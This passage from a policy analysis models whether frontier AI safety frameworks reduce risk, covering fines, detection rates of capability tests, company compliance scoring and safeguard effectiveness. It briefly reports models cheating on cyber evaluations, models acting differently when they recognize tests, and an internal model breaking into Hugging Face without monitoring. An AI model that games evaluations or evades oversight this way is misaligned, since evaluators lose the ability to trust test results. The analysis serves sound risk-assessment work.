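| 3 percent, and the law requires the strict text | Strict text, follows it | Strict text, follows it | 4 months |

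Without a fine, Company B follows the strict text at a net cost of 417 − 350 = $67 million. A 3 percent fine adds an expected $90 million for accidents (0.2 × 450), raising the total to $157 million, so B switches to the weak text at $104 million. Company A also switches, because the fine makes breaking the strict text too expensive. SB 53's maximum fine is too small to change either decision.

The large fine raises the share of companies following their frameworks from half to all, but it halves the combined delay. An analyst who looked only at compliance would consider it a success. If both companies were like A, the same fine would increase the combined delay from zero to one month. The fine's effect therefore depends on how many companies would have kept strict promises without it.

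A policy model should treat stringency and compliance as linked choices. The company first chooses the text of its framework, knowing the penalty, and then decides whether to follow it once a dangerous AI model is ready. The analyst solves this backward, working out whether the company would comply with each possible text and then which text leaves it best off. In the five-factor model from earlier, the text determines coverage and how effective the required safeguards are, so an analyst who raises compliance to represent a new penalty should recalculate those factors as well.

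In the model, a legal minimum limits how weak a framework's text can be. The EU's law comes closest to setting one because its duty to reduce risk applies whatever the company has written, though companies still set their own criteria for acceptable risk under the code. The state laws limit what a framework can leave out by requiring companies to address ten topics, but an analyst should set the minimum stringency under those laws close to zero.

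## Whether tests detect a crossed threshold in time

A company can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous AI model, because most of the safeguards apply only once the company has recognized the danger. The detection probability in the five-factor model represents the chance that it does, and the worked example set this at 0.8 without evidence. A better estimate is hard to find because nobody has an independent list of the AI models that crossed a threshold, which is needed to count how many the tests caught.

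### From a test to a verdict

Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They try to draw out everything the model can do by providing suitable tools, repeated attempts and enough computing power. They then compare its score with an alarm line, the score at which they treat the model as possibly dangerous. Experts then decide whether the model has crossed the framework's actual threshold, which usually concerns what people could do with the model outside the laboratory.

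Testing can miss a dangerous model at each step. The tasks may leave out part of the danger. Anterola and colleagues note that most biology tests cover the information a model can provide, while researchers haven't agreed on tests for preparing a pathogen as a weapon or for spreading it. Experts can also explain away an alarming score. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. Under a tight deadline, people may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then work to justify dismissing it.

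Sometimes the threshold itself is unclear. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company found it hard to be confident whether a model passes even its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The upper threshold, read literally, already covered "many models", which Anthropic said wasn't the risk it had in mind. Two careful experts could therefore see the same results and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

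Anthropic bases some of its verdicts on several kinds of evidence. To judge the autonomy of Claude Mythos Preview, it considered task-based tests, an internal survey, examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers, the trend in capabilities, and outside testing. This makes one bad test less likely to decide the outcome, but it also means that an analyst cannot look up an error rate for the overall verdict.

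### What a pass means

The errors of a single test are easier to work out. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of safe models that it passes. The table uses invented numbers to compare two alarm lines for the same test, assuming that 20 of every 100 new models are over a threshold.

| Per 100 models | Higher alarm line | Lower alarm line |
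|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Safe models flagged, out of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| All models flagged | 24 | 43 |
| Chance that a model that passes is over the threshold | 4/76 ≈ 5.3% | 1/57 ≈ 1.8% |

With the higher line, a model that passes has a 5.3 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 20 percent before the test. Lowering the line reduces that chance to 1.8 percent, but the company then has to treat 43 models as dangerous instead of 24, and more than half of the 43 are safe.

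The detection probability in the five-factor model is the test's sensitivity, which is 0.80 or 0.95 here. An analyst who sees that only 5.3 percent of passed models are dangerous might instead enter 0.947, the share that are not dangerous, which would greatly overstate how often the test catches dangerous models.

The same pass also becomes less reassuring as models approach a threshold. If half of all new models were over it, a model that passed at the higher line would still have an 18 percent chance of being dangerous (10/55). A company that reuses last year's test on this year's more capable models therefore gets less reassurance from a pass, even if the test works as well as before.

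The lower line catches three more dangerous models but wrongly flags 16 more safe ones, or about five false alarms for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It seems worthwhile when a missed model could cause a catastrophe, though false alarms also do harm by keeping useful models from network defenders and vaccine developers.

### Safety buffers and precautionary ratings

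A safety buffer is the gap between the alarm line and the level of ability that would be dangerous. A company that leaves a buffer accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses, as in the right-hand column of the table. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests leave such a buffer.

A precautionary rating has a similar effect, but the company decides on it after seeing the results. If a company treats every unclear result as a crossing, its sensitivity can be high even when its test is poor. A company that flags every new model has 100 percent sensitivity and zero specificity, and its test no longer affects the decision.

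An analyst therefore shouldn't use a precautionary rating as evidence that a model was dangerous.

### A 32-step attack as an alarm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

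With only ten runs, testers can miss that a model is able to finish. If its true chance of finishing is 10 percent, it will fail all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The table gives the chance that testers see at least one full completion, assuming that the runs are independent.

| True chance of finishing a run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
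| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

The first column matters because AISI ran some earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five times at the full budget of 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues list no completions for Opus 4.5 in 15 runs and a success rate below 5 percent, but most of those runs stopped at 10 million tokens. Even 15 failures at the full budget would be compatible with a true rate of up to 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. However, Opus 4.5 completed only about 11 steps on average, so it was probably not close to finishing.

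Small samples also make results hard to compare. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs. If a model finished 45 percent of its runs on average, two sets of ten would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 were 2 of 10 in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and 3 of 10 in a later AISI post.

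Frontier developers could easily afford more runs. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so fifty runs would cost about $4,250. The expense grows when every new version of a model needs many runs on hundreds of tasks, so it makes sense to spend the most on rerunning tests whose results are closest to an alarm line.

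Attacking the range is also easier than attacking a well-protected company, because the range has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. A completed run is therefore decent evidence that a model has crossed a threshold for attacks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it has crossed one for attacks on hardened targets, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

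### The proposed rule for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., July 2026) proposes using this range as a common alarm for all developers. A model would trigger stronger safeguards when its rate of full completions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and the budget of 100 million tokens. The rule doesn't decide whether a company may release the model, and it doesn't depend on the paper's estimates of expected harm.

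Testers would use a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of true success rates compatible with a small number of successes. If a model completes 2 of 10 runs, its observed success rate is 20 percent, but the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. If the true rate were below that range, the chance of two or more completions in 10 runs would be less than about 2.5 percent. If it were above the range, the chance of two or fewer would be less than about 2.5 percent.

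The rule fires if the lower end of the interval is above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose this wording so that one lucky run wouldn't decide the result, but in practice the rule fires on the first completion, however many runs the testers do. With one completion in 10 runs, for example, the lower end is about 0.0025.

That may be the better rule anyway. A model is very unlikely to complete a 32-step network attack by accident, so one success is much more informative than one failure. If the rule instead required the lower end to exceed 5 percent, a model would need three completions in ten to trigger it. GPT-5.5 would not have triggered that rule with AISI's first result, but would have with the second. A model with a true completion rate of 30 percent would avoid triggering it 38 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent under the rule as written.

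A test can still give a false alarm if a model completes the task by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of each apparent success before counting it.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a safety buffer. The rule fires only after a model has carried out the whole attack, when the company may already be using the model internally. An alarm set at an average of 15 steps would have gone off for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview finished the range, although that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. The proposal also includes higher alarms for models that find new vulnerabilities on their own and for models that break into hardened targets. Two models had passed the lowest alarm by April, so the higher ones now matter more, but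 they are less developed.

### When tests run out

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Testers can then tell that a model is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require, but not how much more it can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved each of the six longest tasks in its narrower cyber tests on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, was also no longer useful for warning that a threshold had been crossed, because the top score was already about 93 percent.

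Bova and colleagues show what this does to detection. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, the chance that they have missed the crossing by the time a model reaches level y is

e^(−k × (y − 5)).

One of their scenarios corresponds to k = 0.5. By the time the AI model reaches level 10, the probability that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8 percent. If the testers have few tests for the most severe dangers, so that k falls to 0.1 above level 6, that probability rises to e^(−0.9), or 41 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out false alarms.

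The same formula shows why an analyst has to decide how late a detection may come. With k = 0.5 throughout, the tests eventually detect 92 percent of crossings, but only 39 percent by the time the model is one unit past the threshold. For a framework that is supposed to act before release, the analyst needs the detection rate within a set distance of the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests just above the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers, so that testers can follow steady progress without missing a sudden jump.

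### Results that depend on the budget

A model can also look safe because testers stopped it too early. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

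AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the alarm line were 20 percent, only the test with the larger token budget would detect that the model had crossed it. A criminal group or government with enough money wouldn't stop at the testers' limit, so the relevant budget is the attacker's. AISI cautions that success may not rise with the token budget in this way outside cyber tasks, and that METR's results suggest it doesn't for all software engineering tasks.

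AISI limits its long-running series of narrow tests to a low budget of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It says that this understates what the models can do. Using such a series as a safety check would be a mistake, because it is designed to measure a trend.

A verdict can also change after later tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that involves industrial systems. It warned that the failure didn't prove much, because the model had got stuck on ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial ones. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A company that tests only when it launches a model under a new name would have missed the change.

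Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues think dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### How far ability can rise between tests

Evaluators often measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that the time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

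If the doubling time is D months and a company tests every T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between tests.

| Doubling time | Tests every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.68 |
| 5.7 months | 1.13 | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| 4.7 months | 1.16 | 1.56 | 2.42 |

Suppose danger begins at a horizon of 10 hours and the company tests every six months. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 1.68 between tests, so the company needs an alarm line at about 5.9 hours. If the true doubling time is 4.7 months, a model just below that line could reach 14.4 hours before the next test. The company would have to lower the line to 4.1 hours, or keep it at 5.9 hours and test about every three and a half months.

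These factors describe an average trend, and individual models can jump well above it. The estimates also rely on little data. AISI has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and leaving out any one model moves the estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

How soon tests detect a crossed threshold depends on both their frequency and their sensitivity. If a model crosses the threshold at a random time between six-monthly tests, the next test comes three months later on average. If each test has a sensitivity of 80 percent, misses add an average of 1.5 months, bringing the expected delay to 4.5 months. Testing every three months halves the delay to 2.25 months. But this assumes that a miss on one test doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. A second test with the same tasks and the same low budget may well fail for the same reason as the first.

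Most companies also test new models before release, even when no regular test is due. Regular tests matter more for models that a company keeps improving while using them internally, and for released models that gain better tools.

### What developers and evaluators reply

Developers can answer that an alarm only starts a further assessment. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes a threshold for a model's abilities from one for whether the model is safe to deploy with its safeguards. A false alarm at the first threshold needn't block a release, so companies can use sensitive tests. Anthropic's worry about rushed tests is a reasonable objection to frequent testing, though automated tests with large budgets probably reduce the problem.

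Skeptics think the tests exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes their argument that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, even though it performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the tests overstate the risk, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and a catastrophe could remain unlikely in any given month even if the model made one several times more likely.

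Evaluators are responding mainly by improving their tests. AISI is adding active defenses to its ranges and building harder ones. Outside testing can also improve detection while flagging fewer models than a lower alarm line would. If a second test has the same 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity as the first and makes independent errors, flagging every model that fails either test catches 96 percent of dangerous models. This rule flags 34 of every 100 models, compared with 43 for the lower line. The gain disappears if both teams use the same tasks, budget and access to the model.

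### Choosing a detection probability

To measure sensitivity directly, researchers would have to run a company's normal process on models whose true abilities they already knew and count how many it flagged. The results above measure only parts of the problem, such as small samples and low budgets, so they don't support a single number for the whole process.

They do suggest that the number differs between cases. For a new flagship model and a danger the company already suspects, the probability of detection before release may be close to 1, because Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards without waiting for proof. It is probably lower for models in internal use, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. For sabotage and automated research, there is too little evidence for even a rough estimate.

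An analyst could try a range of 0.4 to 0.95 for the probability that tests detect a crossed threshold in time. The lower end is the chance of seeing at least one pass in ten runs of a test that a dangerous model passes only 5 percent of the time. The upper end assumes a generous safety buffer. With the other inputs of the five-factor example unchanged, the frameworks would remove 11 to 27 percent of the hazard. Both ends rest on assumptions, and the probability could be below 0.4 for a company that tests with too small a budget or the wrong tasks.

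## Whether companies keep to their frameworks

In the five-factor model, the compliance rate is the chance that a company does what its framework requires once its tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. The worked example used rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for three companies but gave no evidence for them. Several scores of company frameworks have been published, but most measure how demanding the text is, so a company that ignores a strict framework can score higher than one that follows a vague framework to the letter. A company can also rewrite a promise shortly before it would have become burdensome, and then no violation appears on its record.

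An analyst needs separate figures for how strict a framework's text is, how closely the company follows it, and how often the company changed the text before it would have applied.

### How strict the texts are

The most detailed scores of the texts come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10 means the framework barely mentions the practice, and 50 means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others then reviewed all 780 scores.

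The criteria fall under four headings with equal weight.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
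| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores partly reflect what companies have chosen to promise. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries already have practices to copy, such as risk officers and internal audits. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit.

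The frameworks score highest on describing how the company decides whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. They score much lower on the specifics that would determine that decision. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The best score on halting development when safeguards fall short is 50 percent, shared by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6 percent.

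These percentages are grades for the written frameworks, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't measure how many of its promises the company keeps or how much risk it removes. That score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's score for themselves.

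### Grades for the whole company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

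Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Others cover watermarks, users' privacy, military contracts and protection for whistleblowers, so the overall grade is a poor measure of how strict a company's framework is or whether the company keeps to it. Even the grade for frameworks depends partly on other things. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework but got a D-minus, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, which put them just below xAI, which has a framework and got a D.

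The Future of Life Institute's framework grades rank the five companies that both studies cover in the same order as SaferAI's scores, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading.

Changes in a company's rank between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition for which the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI, for the first time, did not return the institute's survey. The fall could reflect worse conduct, less disclosure or a change in how the institute assessed companies.

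### A text that guarantees nothing

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's clauses by whether each allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They also compared the risks the framework covers with 24 risk categories from the research literature.

Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework recommends evaluations in three of the 24 categories and requires none. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, sets its resources, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board may reverse his decisions but doesn't have to. Coggins and colleagues also object that OpenAI can release models with "Medium" abilities to cause severe harm without extra safeguards, since the framework no longer mentions that level.

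The finding about the chief executive is the most useful for a policy model, because it means he could release a High or Critical model against his safety staff's advice without breaking the framework. The objection about Medium models is weaker, since any threshold lets through the models below it. The claim that the framework requires nothing follows partly from the method, because Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework is only a PDF file, which would be true of any company's policy. Their paper also predates California's SB 53, which now penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

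OpenAI has since added safeguards as a precaution and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although on this reading its framework required neither. A strictness score therefore measures the least a company could do and still comply, and the company may do much better in practice.

### What companies did with earlier promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied what companies did rather than how their commitments were worded. They split the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 on into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

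The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), Anthropic scored 80 percent and Google 77 percent, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met only four indicators (13 percent). Protection of model weights did worst. Eleven companies had published nothing that counted, and the average was about 17 percent. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, which is higher than the individual scores it describes allow.)

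A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the scores of one are also too generous. Companies that don't generate images or audio got full marks for watermarking them, and Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides child abuse.

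Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 article for which *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment. All except Inflection replied. The article reported progress on adversarial testing and watermarks but less on sharing information, which largely agrees with the later scores.

Neither study shows that the commitments changed how companies behaved. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average and the eight that signed two months later scored 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better.

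Twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by September 2026. Publishing a framework is much easier than delaying a valuable model, so a company's failure to publish is some reason to doubt that it would keep harder promises, but publication is much weaker evidence that it would delay a model.

### Disputed cases

The table applies the distinction between text, conduct and revision to six cases.

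| Case | Text at the time | What the company did | Possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, an early round of tests | Tests every three months | Finished three days late | Minor breach, admitted |
| xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | Share evaluation results | Released the model without a model card | Breach of a draft |
| xAI, cyber thresholds, August 2025 | Specific thresholds in a draft | Left them out of the final text | Text changed |
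| Anthropic, pause pledge, February 2026 | Pause without adequate safeguards | Dropped the pledge before it had to pause | Text changed; breach disputed |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Had not rated the model Critical and did not monitor the run | Missed detection |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sufficient safeguards before release | Held the model back | Kept |

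SaferAI's researchers cite xAI's release of Grok 4 as an example of a company not following through. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, released Grok 4 in July, and published the final framework in August. The draft contained thresholds for cyber abilities that Grok 4 exceeded, so if xAI had adopted it unchanged, the company would already have had a model on the market that exceeded its own thresholds. The final version left the thresholds out and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Someone coding compliance strictly could argue that the draft wasn't binding.

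Anthropic's decision to drop a pledge raises a similar dispute. Coding the decision as a change to the framework's text records what happened but leaves open whether it was also a breach.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and the company had underestimated this model's capabilities. An analyst who coded the case as a breach and also lowered the detection probability because of it would count the same failure twice.

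SB 53 adds another kind of dispute, because a company that breaches its own framework can now also be in breach of state law. SaferAI's researchers consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A coding sheet should therefore record whether the company admitted the breach, an outsider alleged it or a regulator found it.

### When the text changes first

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework loosened promises without deleting them. An earlier threshold for automated research referred to doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, while the new one refers to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, with no number. The company had also said it would update its safety cases through adversarial testing, but in the revision it said it might update them if it considered this necessary. SaferAI's researchers point out that a company may simplify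 its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the company publishes a reason for each change.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

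An analyst can capture such changes by calculating compliance twice, against the current text and against the text of a year earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that events during the year required a company to act on ten promises in last year's text. The company had removed three of them beforehand and didn't do what they required. It kept six of the other seven. Its compliance is 86 percent against the current text (6/7) and 60 percent against the old one (6/10). The lower figure is too harsh if the removed requirements had turned out to be useless, so the analyst should also record the company's stated reason for removing them.

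### Building an index

A coding sheet needs one row for each promise in each version of a framework. The columns record when that version was in force, what triggers the promise, what the company must then do, how firm the wording is, whether the trigger occurred, and what the company did. The last column should have separate codes for "not triggered" and "no public evidence", because a yes-or-no code counts the first as success or the second as failure, as in the White House study.

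At least two people should code every row without seeing each other's answers. In the White House study, the two raters agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. Two people who answered at random would also agree often, so statisticians correct for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both raters said yes 53 percent of the time, the final average, they would agree by chance about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Their observed agreement of 75.6 percent then gives a kappa of (0.756 − 0.50) / 0.50 ≈ 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial, but a kappa of 0.51 would usually be labeled moderate. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, and frameworks full of phrases like "as appropriate" would probably cause disagreement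 for the same reason.

The weights given to strictness, stability and conduct can decide which of two companies scores higher. The example here uses two invented companies. Strictness is the share of harm that a framework's text would prevent if the company followed it. Stability is the share of promises still in the text when their trigger occurs, and conduct is the share of those remaining promises that the company keeps.

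| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | 80 | 40 |
| Conduct | 50 | 90 |
| Stability | 40 | 70 |
| Index with weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent | 66 | 56 |
| Index with weights of 20, 60 and 20 percent | 54 | 76 |

Company X ranks first if strictness is given the most weight, and Company Y does if conduct is. SaferAI's results also depend on the weighting. Anthropic is just ahead of OpenAI because of its high governance score, and without governance OpenAI would lead by 33 to 29 percent.

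A strict promise prevents nothing if the company drops or ignores it, so the five-factor model should use the product of strictness, conduct and stability instead of either index for Companies X and Y. By this calculation, Company X's framework prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the harm, and Company Y's prevents 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 25 percent. Strictness corresponds to coverage and safeguard effectiveness in the model, and conduct times stability gives the compliance rate. An analyst can't enter SaferAI's percentages directly, because the inputs must be real shares and a grade of 50 for "moderately addressed" is not a probability of one half.

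The index also needs dates, because companies revise their frameworks. A model that Anthropic released in January 2026 was covered by version 2.2 of its framework and one released in March by version 3.0, so an average over the year would not describe either version.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders rarely know how many times a company's commitments came due, so they usually can't calculate its compliance rate. They don't see which internal models came close to a threshold, what the safety staff advised, or how well the company guards its weights. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. SaferAI's researchers can't tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents suggest.

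Small samples also make breach rates hard to estimate. If a company had faced six threshold crossings and kept its promise every time, its true breach rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

Hidden breaches affect the estimate even more. Suppose 20 promises fell due and the public knows of one breach. If the public learns of only one breach in four, the best estimate is four breaches and a compliance rate of 80 percent, rather than the 95 percent found by counting only the known breach.

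Because there is so little evidence, an analyst could reasonably try compliance rates from 0.5 to 0.95 for all developers. With the other inputs of the five-factor example unchanged, the frameworks would remove 16 to 30 percent of the hazard. The 0.5 rate is close to the average in the White House study, but that study measured different promises, so the rate is a guess about how companies behave when nobody can check. Compliance is probably higher for visible promises, such as publishing a system card, than for burdensome ones that only employees can observe.

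Evaluators embedded in a company, with the same access as employees, could supply much of the missing data on how often a framework applied. They could record each model that approached a threshold, the date of each test and the advice that managers overruled. They could also see internal use, which outside tests often miss. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use.

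The independence of outside evaluators would depend on the terms they work under. The institute's reviewers note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and SaferAI found no framework in which a company promises to let evaluators publish their findings without interference.

An audit's value depends on its scope. In its framework, G42 promises a yearly external audit of compliance. Anthropic also promised roughly yearly reviews in version 2.2 of its policy, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that managers received a safeguards report on time without checking whether the safeguards worked.

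Better checks can also make a company's record look worse while its conduct improves. In the example with 20 promises, suppose that audits begin, actual breaches fall from four to two, and auditors find 80 percent of them. The expected number of known breaches rises from 1 to 1.6. An analyst comparing the years before and after would conclude that compliance had fallen, unless the coding sheet recorded how likely a breach was to be discovered.

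## How much safeguards reduce expected harm

Even if a company detects a dangerous ability and follows its framework exactly, the result depends on how well the safeguards work. The five-factor example assumed they remove 70 percent of expected harm, but the frameworks contain no such figure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that companies measure what their models can do but not the resulting risk, so they can't know how much their safeguards reduce it.

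An analyst who wants to know needs three estimates of yearly harm: B without the AI model, U with the model but no safeguards, and S with both. Safeguard effectiveness is then

(U − S) / (U − B).

If B is 100 deaths, U is 300 and S is 140 (invented numbers), the safeguards remove 160 of the 200 deaths that the model would add, or 80 percent. Dividing by all 300 deaths would give only 53 percent, because that total includes 100 deaths that would happen without the model. Most published work estimates B and U, and there is much less evidence on S.

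### From attack steps to expected harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm separately for each kind of attack, defined by a type of attacker, a target and a method. Cyberattacks have 560 such combinations, so the paper discards the implausible ones and keeps a small set to represent the rest. It then splits each attack into steps and estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying these four gives the expected yearly harm.

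The table works through an invented ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. An attempt has to succeed at all three steps. In the last column, the AI model refuses to help attackers break in.

| | Without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI, help with breaking in refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Chance of breaking in | 30% | 45% | 33% |
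| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $120 million | $432 million | $317 million |

The safeguard removes four-fifths of the AI's help with breaking in but only 37 percent of the added harm (115/312), because attackers still make more attempts, spread more easily and do more damage. If the company also prevented the 600 extra attempts, for example by banning accounts, the expected harm would fall to $198 million and effectiveness would rise to 75 percent.

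Some steps can be completed by more than one route. If attackers have a 30 percent chance of breaking in by tricking an employee and a 20 percent chance of breaking in through a software flaw, and can try both independently, their overall chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 percent. A safeguard that blocks AI help with one route leaves the other open.

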